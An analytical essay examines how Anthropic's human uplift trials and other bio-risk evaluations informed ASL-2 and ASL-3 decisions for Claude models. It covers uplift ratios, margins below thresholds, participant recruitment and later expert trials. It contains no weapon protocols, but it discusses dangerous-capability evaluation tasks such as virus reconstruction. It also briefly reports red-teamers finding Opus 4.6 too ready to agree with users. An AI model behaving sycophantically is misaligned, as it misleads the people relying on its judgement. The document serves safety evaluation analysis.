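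### Why 2.53× was not low enough

In May, Claude Opus 4's ratio of 2.53× was also below 2.8×, the highest ratio that Anthropic considered acceptable. Yet Anthropic described the result as "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". This is consistent with the RSP, which requires more than a score below the threshold to rule out ASL-3.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below to leave a margin in case someone fine-tuned or stole the model in the months after testing. The margin below 2.8× therefore matters as well as the ratio itself.

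| Model | Uplift ratio | Increase that would bring it to 2.8× | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original rubric | About 2.1× | 33% | ASL-2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, updated rubric | 1.53× | 83% | ASL-2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70× | 65% | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53× | 11% | ASL-3 |

An 11% margin is smaller than the uncertainty from having only 8 to 10 people in each group. Anthropic has not published how large a margin it needs. The table suggests that 33% was enough in February and 11% was too little in May, but Anthropic changed the rubric in between and weighed other evidence each time.

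A footnote in version 2.2, however, allowed the Responsible Scaling Officer to limit further training of a model "just barely below" the threshold until ASL-3 measures were in place. The footnote is attached to the sentence about keeping ASL-2, so a model close to the threshold could apparently stay at ASL-2 if Anthropic was confident that it was below. A much larger trial with the same 2.53× result might have supported ASL-2 for Claude Opus 4, if the other tests had agreed.

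### The other evidence on Claude Opus 4

The main results that Anthropic used to judge the two models against the ASL-3 threshold did not agree. The table compares the trial with the others.

| Evidence | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.8× or less acceptable, 5× or more significant risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Deloitte red-teaming | None fixed | Substantially more risk in some parts of the pathway | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |
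| Virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Virology task 2 | Same | 0.720 | 0.635 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Public biology benchmark, four parts | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Near human level on three |

Claude Opus 4 crossed a specific rule-in threshold on only one test in the table, the first virology task. Anthropic said the model's higher performance on both virology tasks increased its concern. However, the score of 0.83 was the best of five attempts, and a beginner might not know which attempt to trust. Anthropic made a similar point about a different biology test, where it preferred the average to the best of 30 answers because an adversary could not check which ones were correct. The gains on the virology tasks came mainly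 from the design component, not the laboratory protocols.

Deloitte's red-teamers gave the most direct expert judgement. Several of Anthropic's outside testing partners also reported that Claude Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Anthropic did not name the partners or describe the difference, so their claim is hard to weigh.

On the knowledge questions, however, Claude Opus 4 did no better than Claude Sonnet 4, and both scored slightly lower than earlier Claude models. Anthropic gave this result little weight because human grading made the scores unreliable.

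### What would stand without the trial

The decision on Claude Opus 4 would almost certainly have been the same without the trial results. The virology tasks and the red-teaming were enough to prevent Anthropic from confidently ruling out the need for ASL-3, and the RSP required no more than that to apply the standard. Anthropic also said that its testing concentrated on ruling out ASL-4 for both Claude 4 models and ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, so ruling out ASL-3 for Opus 4 was not its main aim.

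The trial made the decision easier to defend because it was the only one of these tests in which people had to turn the model's help into a plan. If the ratio had been much lower, Anthropic would have had to reconcile the model's good results on its own with how little it helped the people using it.

Claude Sonnet 4's virology scores of 0.55 and 0.635 were in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule called for more evaluation. Its score on the virology questions with images was above the expert average. Anthropic wrote that the model's improvements "did not approach" the thresholds of concern, which is too favourable a description of those results. Without the trial, the case for ASL-2 would have rested largely on Deloitte's opinion, the unreliable knowledge questions and the comparison with Claude Opus 4. The trial's 1.70× ratio was the clearest number supporting ASL-2, although it came from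 an early snapshot and Anthropic called it an initial result.

Readers cannot tell how the decision-makers weighed these items, because Anthropic published the evidence and the conclusion without ranking the tests. Ho and Berg acknowledged that the process for activating ASL-3 could be called rather opaque.

### Whether other participants could have changed the decisions

The February decision was the most sensitive to who took part. If the assisted averages had stayed at 50% and 57%, control averages of about 19.8% and 22.5% would have produced a ratio of 2.53×, the figure that Anthropic felt unable to dismiss in May. The actual control groups averaged only 4 to 5 percentage points higher. People with no knowledge of biology could plausibly have scored that much lower without Claude, although they would probably have scored lower with it too.

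If the participants had been trained biologists, one of them might have used Claude to write a plan without critical failures, and Anthropic would have lost its other argument from the trial. Either change would have made ASL-2 harder to justify but would not have required ASL-3 by itself.

No realistic choice of trial participants would have changed the safeguards Claude Opus 4 launched with. Less knowledgeable participants might have pushed the ratio above 2.8×, which would only have confirmed ASL-3. Even if more knowledgeable participants had brought it below 2×, the virology score and Deloitte's report would still have supported ASL-3. The choice could have mattered later, because Anthropic reserved the right to return the model to ASL-2 if further testing showed that it was below the threshold, and a low ratio from a trial of biologists would have been a poor reason to do so.

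Claude Sonnet 4 had a larger margin for error, but two moderate errors in the same direction could have accounted for the gap between its uplift and Claude Opus 4's 2.53×. With the assisted average at 42%, the control group would have had to score 16.6% instead of 25% for the uplift to reach 2.53×. The finished model was also probably more capable than the snapshot in the trial. If it had raised the assisted average to 50%, a control average of about 20% would have been enough.

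### Which mistake would have cost more

If the ASL-3 protections are unnecessary, they waste money and inconvenience users, but Anthropic can switch them off. In its announcement, Anthropic expected the classifiers to add moderate computing costs and occasionally to affect legitimate questions. Its chief executive, Amodei, later wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the classifiers made up close to 5% of the total cost of running some models.

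The work that began after February made it much easier for Anthropic to be cautious about Claude Opus 4. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic had needed ASL-3 safeguards and lacked them, it would have had to find interim measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those failed, Anthropic had promised to withdraw the model or even delete its weights, and it would have had to pause the training of comparable or stronger models until its security was good enough.

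Leaving a dangerous model at ASL-2 is a worse mistake than applying ASL-3 protections to a model that doesn't need them. Anthropic can add classifiers to a model after release, but it cannot recover stolen weights or take back advice an attacker has already received. Amodei thought a major biological attack could cause millions of deaths. Even if a given model is very unlikely to make such an attack possible, the expected harm could easily exceed the cost of the classifiers.

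The two decisions in favour of ASL-2 were the ones that a different pool of participants might have changed, and for those the dangerous error is a ratio that is too low. Organisers who cannot find an exact match for the threshold actor should therefore prefer participants likely to produce a ratio that is too high, such as people who know little biology but are very good at using AI models. A pool of biologists with little experience of AI would risk producing a ratio that is too low. Anthropic did take some precautions around Claude 3.7 Sonnet by speeding up work on targeted classifiers and monitoring while the model remained at ASL-2.

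### How Anthropic described the result in public

On the day Claude Opus 4 launched, TIME published an interview with Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, in Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Kaplan said only that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out", and did not claim to know that it was risky. He said the trials showed "significantly greater" performance than Google search or earlier models. The article gives no ratio and does not mention that every plan contained a critical failure.

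Kaplan's description of the attacker was looser than the RSP's. His example was a "novice terrorist" like Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. McVeigh was a former soldier without a university degree, so he had less formal education than the RSP's example, a STEM graduate. Perrigo also described the trials as measuring help to a novice, and a reader would naturally assume that the participants resembled such a person. Anthropic used the word "novices" in both system cards but did not define it for the trials or publish the participants' backgrounds, so a reader cannot check how close the resemblance was.

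In its September 2025 article, Anthropic described the results in terms of participants' plans, again giving no ratio and making no claim about anyone's chance of success. It wrote that people with Claude 4 models received much higher scores and made fewer critical failures, but called the trials imperfect proxies for real attempts. It classed AI-assisted biological attacks as a low-probability, high-impact risk and acknowledged that its own staff debate how large the risk is.

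Amodei went further, writing that Anthropic's measurements as of mid-2025 showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas, and that this led the company to release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The trial's 2.53× falls within that range. If the range came from that figure, Amodei presented a ratio of plan scores as a ratio of chances of success, which the trial cannot support. If success means a plan without critical failures, nobody in either group succeeded, so no ratio of success rates can be calculated.

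A more charitable explanation is that Amodei may have been quoting a probabilistic model that Anthropic also uses to estimate success rates for whole attacks. Outsiders cannot check those estimates because Anthropic has not published them. Amodei hedged with "may" and "perhaps", but his account of the decision is still firmer than the documents from May 2025. In those, Anthropic said it had not determined that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and was applying it as a precaution.

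Outside commentary could also confuse failing to rule out a capability with demonstrating it, which is a much stronger claim. A piece in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called Claude Opus 4 the first AI model to "demonstrate a certain level of capability related to bioweapons", then added that Anthropic could not rule the danger out.

Amodei wrote in his essay that models without safeguards were probably approaching the point where they could help someone with a STEM degree, "but not specifically a biology degree", through the whole process of producing a weapon. The RSP does not exclude biology graduates so plainly. If his wording reflects what Anthropic meant by the CBRN-3 threshold in 2025, the right participants for both trials were people who had not studied biology.

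## Whom later trials recruited

After May 2025, Anthropic stopped running the acquisition trial on its newest models and began recruiting people with doctorates for a harder task. Claude Opus 4 already had the ASL-3 safeguards, so a new acquisition trial on an equally capable model was unlikely to change anything. Anthropic still had to determine whether a model had reached the next threshold, which concerns actors who already have experts.

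### The acquisition trial after Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (August 2025) reports only automated tests for Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic judged the model not notably more capable than Opus 4, so the company's policy required no new testing. Anthropic also ran no uplift studies for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It applied ASL-3 because the model did about as well as Opus 4 on automated biology tests. The November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 does not list the acquisition trial among its ASL-3 tests.

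Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first periodic assessment under the rewritten RSP, explains the policy behind this. Since launching Opus 4, the company has required ASL-3 for every model with similar or greater general capabilities, which it compares using automated tests. It reserves the more expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, where the choice between ASL-2 and ASL-3 is still open. It did not run the acquisition trial for Claude Opus 4.6 and instead reported Opus 4's results of 63% and 2.53×. Its latest human evidence on the task still came from the May 2025 contractors.

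When Anthropic reused the result, it called 2.8× the "ASL-3 threshold" and left out the 5× line. The change is sensible, since 5× was probably unattainable with that control group. But Anthropic also left out the group sizes and the recruiting firms, and wrote that the control group could use the internet "but not our models". Read literally, this allows another company's chatbot, which could have raised the control score. The phrase is more likely a loose paraphrase of the original card, which limited the control group to basic internet resources.

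### Doctorates and a harder task

Anthropic first reported a trial for the next threshold in the Opus 4.5 card. Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric, and "PhD-level experts" had to work out a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. The card also gives results for Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same task, so Anthropic had started testing experts before November, though it did not date those rounds.

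In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic added a creative biology trial, in which molecular biologists wrote reports on novel biological workflows. The trial tested whether the model could raise researchers with strong backgrounds to the level of world-class experts. The table shows what the company disclosed about both kinds of trial. All the trials tested for CBRN-4, the threshold above CBRN-3.

| Trial and model | Participants | Source | Group sizes | Time | Result with Claude | Result that would signal concern |
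|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology protocol, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | PhD-level experts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 1.32×; 9.57 critical failures | Not stated separately |
| Virology protocol, Claude Opus 4 | PhD-level experts | Not stated | Not stated | 2 days | 1.82×; 8.36 critical failures | Not stated separately |
| Virology protocol, Claude Opus 4.5 | PhD-level experts | Not stated | Not stated | 4 days | 1.97×; 5.8 critical failures | Above 2×, or fewer than 4.5 failures |
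| Virology protocol, Claude Opus 4.6 | PhD-level experts | Not stated | Not stated | 3 days | Mean score of 0.52; 6.6 critical failures | Fewer than 1.8 failures |
| Creative biology, Claude Opus 4.6 | Molecular biology PhDs | Not stated | 20 in total | Up to 20 hours over 3 days | About 2× | A significant difference, with some participants fully succeeding |

Opus 4.5 came very close to the 2× line, and the trial was the most notable reason Anthropic gave for doubt about whether the model had crossed the CBRN-4 threshold. The company decided that it had not, but said this was less clear than it would like.

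Dividing each assisted score by its uplift ratio gives the control score. Experts without Claude averaged about 27% in the two-day Opus 4 trial and about 34% in the four-day Opus 4.5 trial. Anthropic attributed the increase to the extra time. This fits the concern that a short deadline holds back people without a model, although the two control groups may also have differed in ability.

The control group in the May 2025 acquisition trial averaged 25%, but this is weak evidence that the contractors were beginners. Trained scientists scored only 27% on a demanding Deloitte rubric after two days with the internet, although the two scores are not directly comparable because the tasks and rubrics were different.

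Experts using Opus 4.6 scored lower on average than those using Opus 4.5 (0.52 against 0.61). Anthropic pointed out that the Opus 4.6 group had one day less. They may also have been weaker virologists. Opus 4.6 did about as well as Opus 4.5 on most of the automated biology tests, so the model was probably not less capable. Differences in people and deadlines were apparently large enough to hide any improvement between models.

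Some of the published figures conflict. Anthropic first reported a score of 0.668 and 5.8 critical failures for the Opus 4.5 group, then 0.61 and 5.6 in the next card, without explaining the change. The February risk report lists 5.6 failures for Opus 4.6, but that model's own card lists 6.6. Anthropic may have copied the Opus 4.5 figure by mistake. Correcting these figures would not move any result across the 1.8 threshold.

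### A line that depends on the assisted group

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered its threshold for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8 out of a possible 18. Fewer failures mean a more helpful model, so the change made it harder for a model to reach the level of concern. Anthropic said it had consulted experts and that the new threshold better represents the bottlenecks people face when carrying out a complex protocol.

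There is a reasonable argument for this, since Anthropic had already noted that a single critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable. If all 18 failures were independent and equally likely, about one protocol in 180 would have none when the average was 4.5, compared with about one in seven when the average was 1.8. A group just under the old threshold would therefore have produced almost no workable protocols.

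Opus 4.6 would not have met either threshold, but the change in threshold may have mattered for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from 2026. Anthropic ran the virology trial for it and another based on a catastrophic biology scenario. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of that part of the card, participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures. If the figure is right, they met the old threshold but were far from the new one.

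A count of failures in the assisted group does not depend on the control group, which reverses the main worry about recruitment. In the 2025 trials, participants who knew too much biology could make a model look safer. Participants who know too little have that effect in the virology trial, because they miss more of the model's mistakes and add some of their own, so a cautious organiser would now recruit the best virologists available.

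"PhD-level experts" does not guarantee that. The phrase could cover a virologist with ten years of lab experience or a recent graduate in plant genetics, and it does not clearly require a doctorate. "Molecular biology PhDs" is more precise, but does not specify how much experience they had or whether they had worked with viruses.

The later cards therefore describe participants' education better than the two 2025 cards did, but they describe recruitment less well. In the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 cards, Anthropic named no recruiting firm for either kind of trial and gave the number of participants only for the creative biology trial. That trial had 20 participants, but Anthropic did not state how many of them had the model or whether they included the people who used Opus 4.5 for comparison. If the 20 were split into two equal groups, each was about the size of the May 2025 groups.

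### Three versions of the expert actor

When Anthropic ran the Opus 4.5 trial, CBRN-4 described a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic interpreted this as raising a second-tier national bioweapons programme to a first-tier one. It admitted that it had a limited understanding of such actors, partly because the relevant information is restricted. Without knowing who works in a second-tier programme, an organiser can't tell whether volunteers with doctorates resemble its staff. The volunteers also seem to have worked alone, whereas a state programme has teams, laboratories and years of its own results.

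The February 2026 rewrite of the RSP replaced the state programme with expert-backed teams. It also limited the threshold to novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The virology trial fits this version poorly, because participants were reconstructing a known virus, but Anthropic still included it in its evidence on novel weapons. The creative biology trial fits better, because participants had to propose something new. The graders did not broadly agree that any of the plans was highly creative or likely to succeed.

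In version 3.3, from May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold again "to better track the threat model of concern". The threshold now depends on whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist for a well-resourced team. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, describes the purpose of Anthropic's tests in much the same way.

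Each definition calls for different participants. The table gives the closest match for each; these are inferences from the wording, not Anthropic's recruitment rules.

| Actor in the threshold | Closest participants | What an internet-only control group shows |
|---|---|---|
| People with basic technical backgrounds | STEM graduates who have not studied biology | How far a beginner gets without a model |
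| Moderately resourced state programme | Teams of working biologists with laboratory support | How good a second-tier programme already is |
| Moderately resourced, expert-backed team, novel weapon | Small teams that include biologists, on a task with no published solution | How inventive such a team is without a model |
| Well-resourced team lacking a leading specialist | Teams of recent PhDs from strong programmes | How far the team gets without the specialist, but not what the specialist would add |

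For the newest definition, a trial needs a third group, helped by a human specialist, in addition to the usual two. Suppose that teams score 40% with the internet, 60% with Claude and 80% with a leading specialist. The uplift ratio for Claude is only 1.5×, but Claude provides half the improvement that the specialist does. If the specialist raised the score only to 62%, the ratio would be the same, and Claude would be almost a complete replacement for the specialist.

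Such a group would be hard to recruit, because Anthropic estimates that only hundreds of these specialists exist. An easier option is to compare the model with specialists directly. Anthropic ran one such test of Mythos Preview with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The model's average exceeded the 75th percentile of a group described in *Section 2* as the top of the American labour market in machine learning and biology. But a test of the model alone cannot show whether a team would recognise and use good advice. The expert red-teamers for Opus 4.6 were doubtful on that point. Anthropic reported that they found the model overconfident, too ready to agree with users and poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones.

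In its risk report, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not help novice-level actors enough to develop a novel weapon. It planned to consider small groups and individuals if models become capable enough to make that plausible. Its human trials for this threshold involved only experts. Extending their result to beginners is reasonable for now, since people without training are unlikely to succeed at a task where PhDs fail even with a model's help.

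### The basic-background threshold is now assumed

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds. In February 2026, it wrote, with high uncertainty, that its models under ASL-3 "potentially do meet" the threshold. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, another unofficial summary, Anthropic later concluded that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold, now called CB-1. By the time of Mythos 5.1, according to MCNAIR, Anthropic already treated several models as able to give such people significant help. It therefore concentrated its assessment of that model on experts.

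No published trial with beginners supports this change. Up to Opus 4.6, Anthropic reasoned mainly by comparison. It could not clear Opus 4, and later models matched or beat Opus 4 on automated tests, so it could not clear them either. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic again used automated tests for CB-1. The reason given in *Claude Mythos Preview* is that the model provides specific, actionable information that saves experts time. That is indirect evidence of how much the model would help a computer science graduate, who might gain more from the same information than an expert, or might be unable to use it.

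Anthropic acknowledged this gap in February. The first reason it gave for its uncertainty about real-world risk was that it does not know threat actors' characteristics and skill levels. It also expected non-experts to need guidance through dozens of queries over weeks or months. A two-day trial cannot measure that kind of help, even with perfectly chosen participants.

Weak evidence is enough for Anthropic's decision, because assuming that a frontier model has crossed the threshold only keeps safeguards in place. That assumption does not help with smaller models that the company wants to leave under ASL-2, so a trial with real beginners would still be useful for those models. One example is Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 0.76 on the first long virology task, higher than Claude Sonnet 4 and within the range where Anthropic's rule calls for more evaluation.

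Anthropic did not state in the risk report whether Haiku 4.5 went through the acquisition trial. For models under ASL-2, Anthropic reported Sonnet 4's average of 42%, and its stated practice was to substitute another model's score if that score was higher. If people wrote plans with Haiku 4.5, they presumably averaged no more than 42%.
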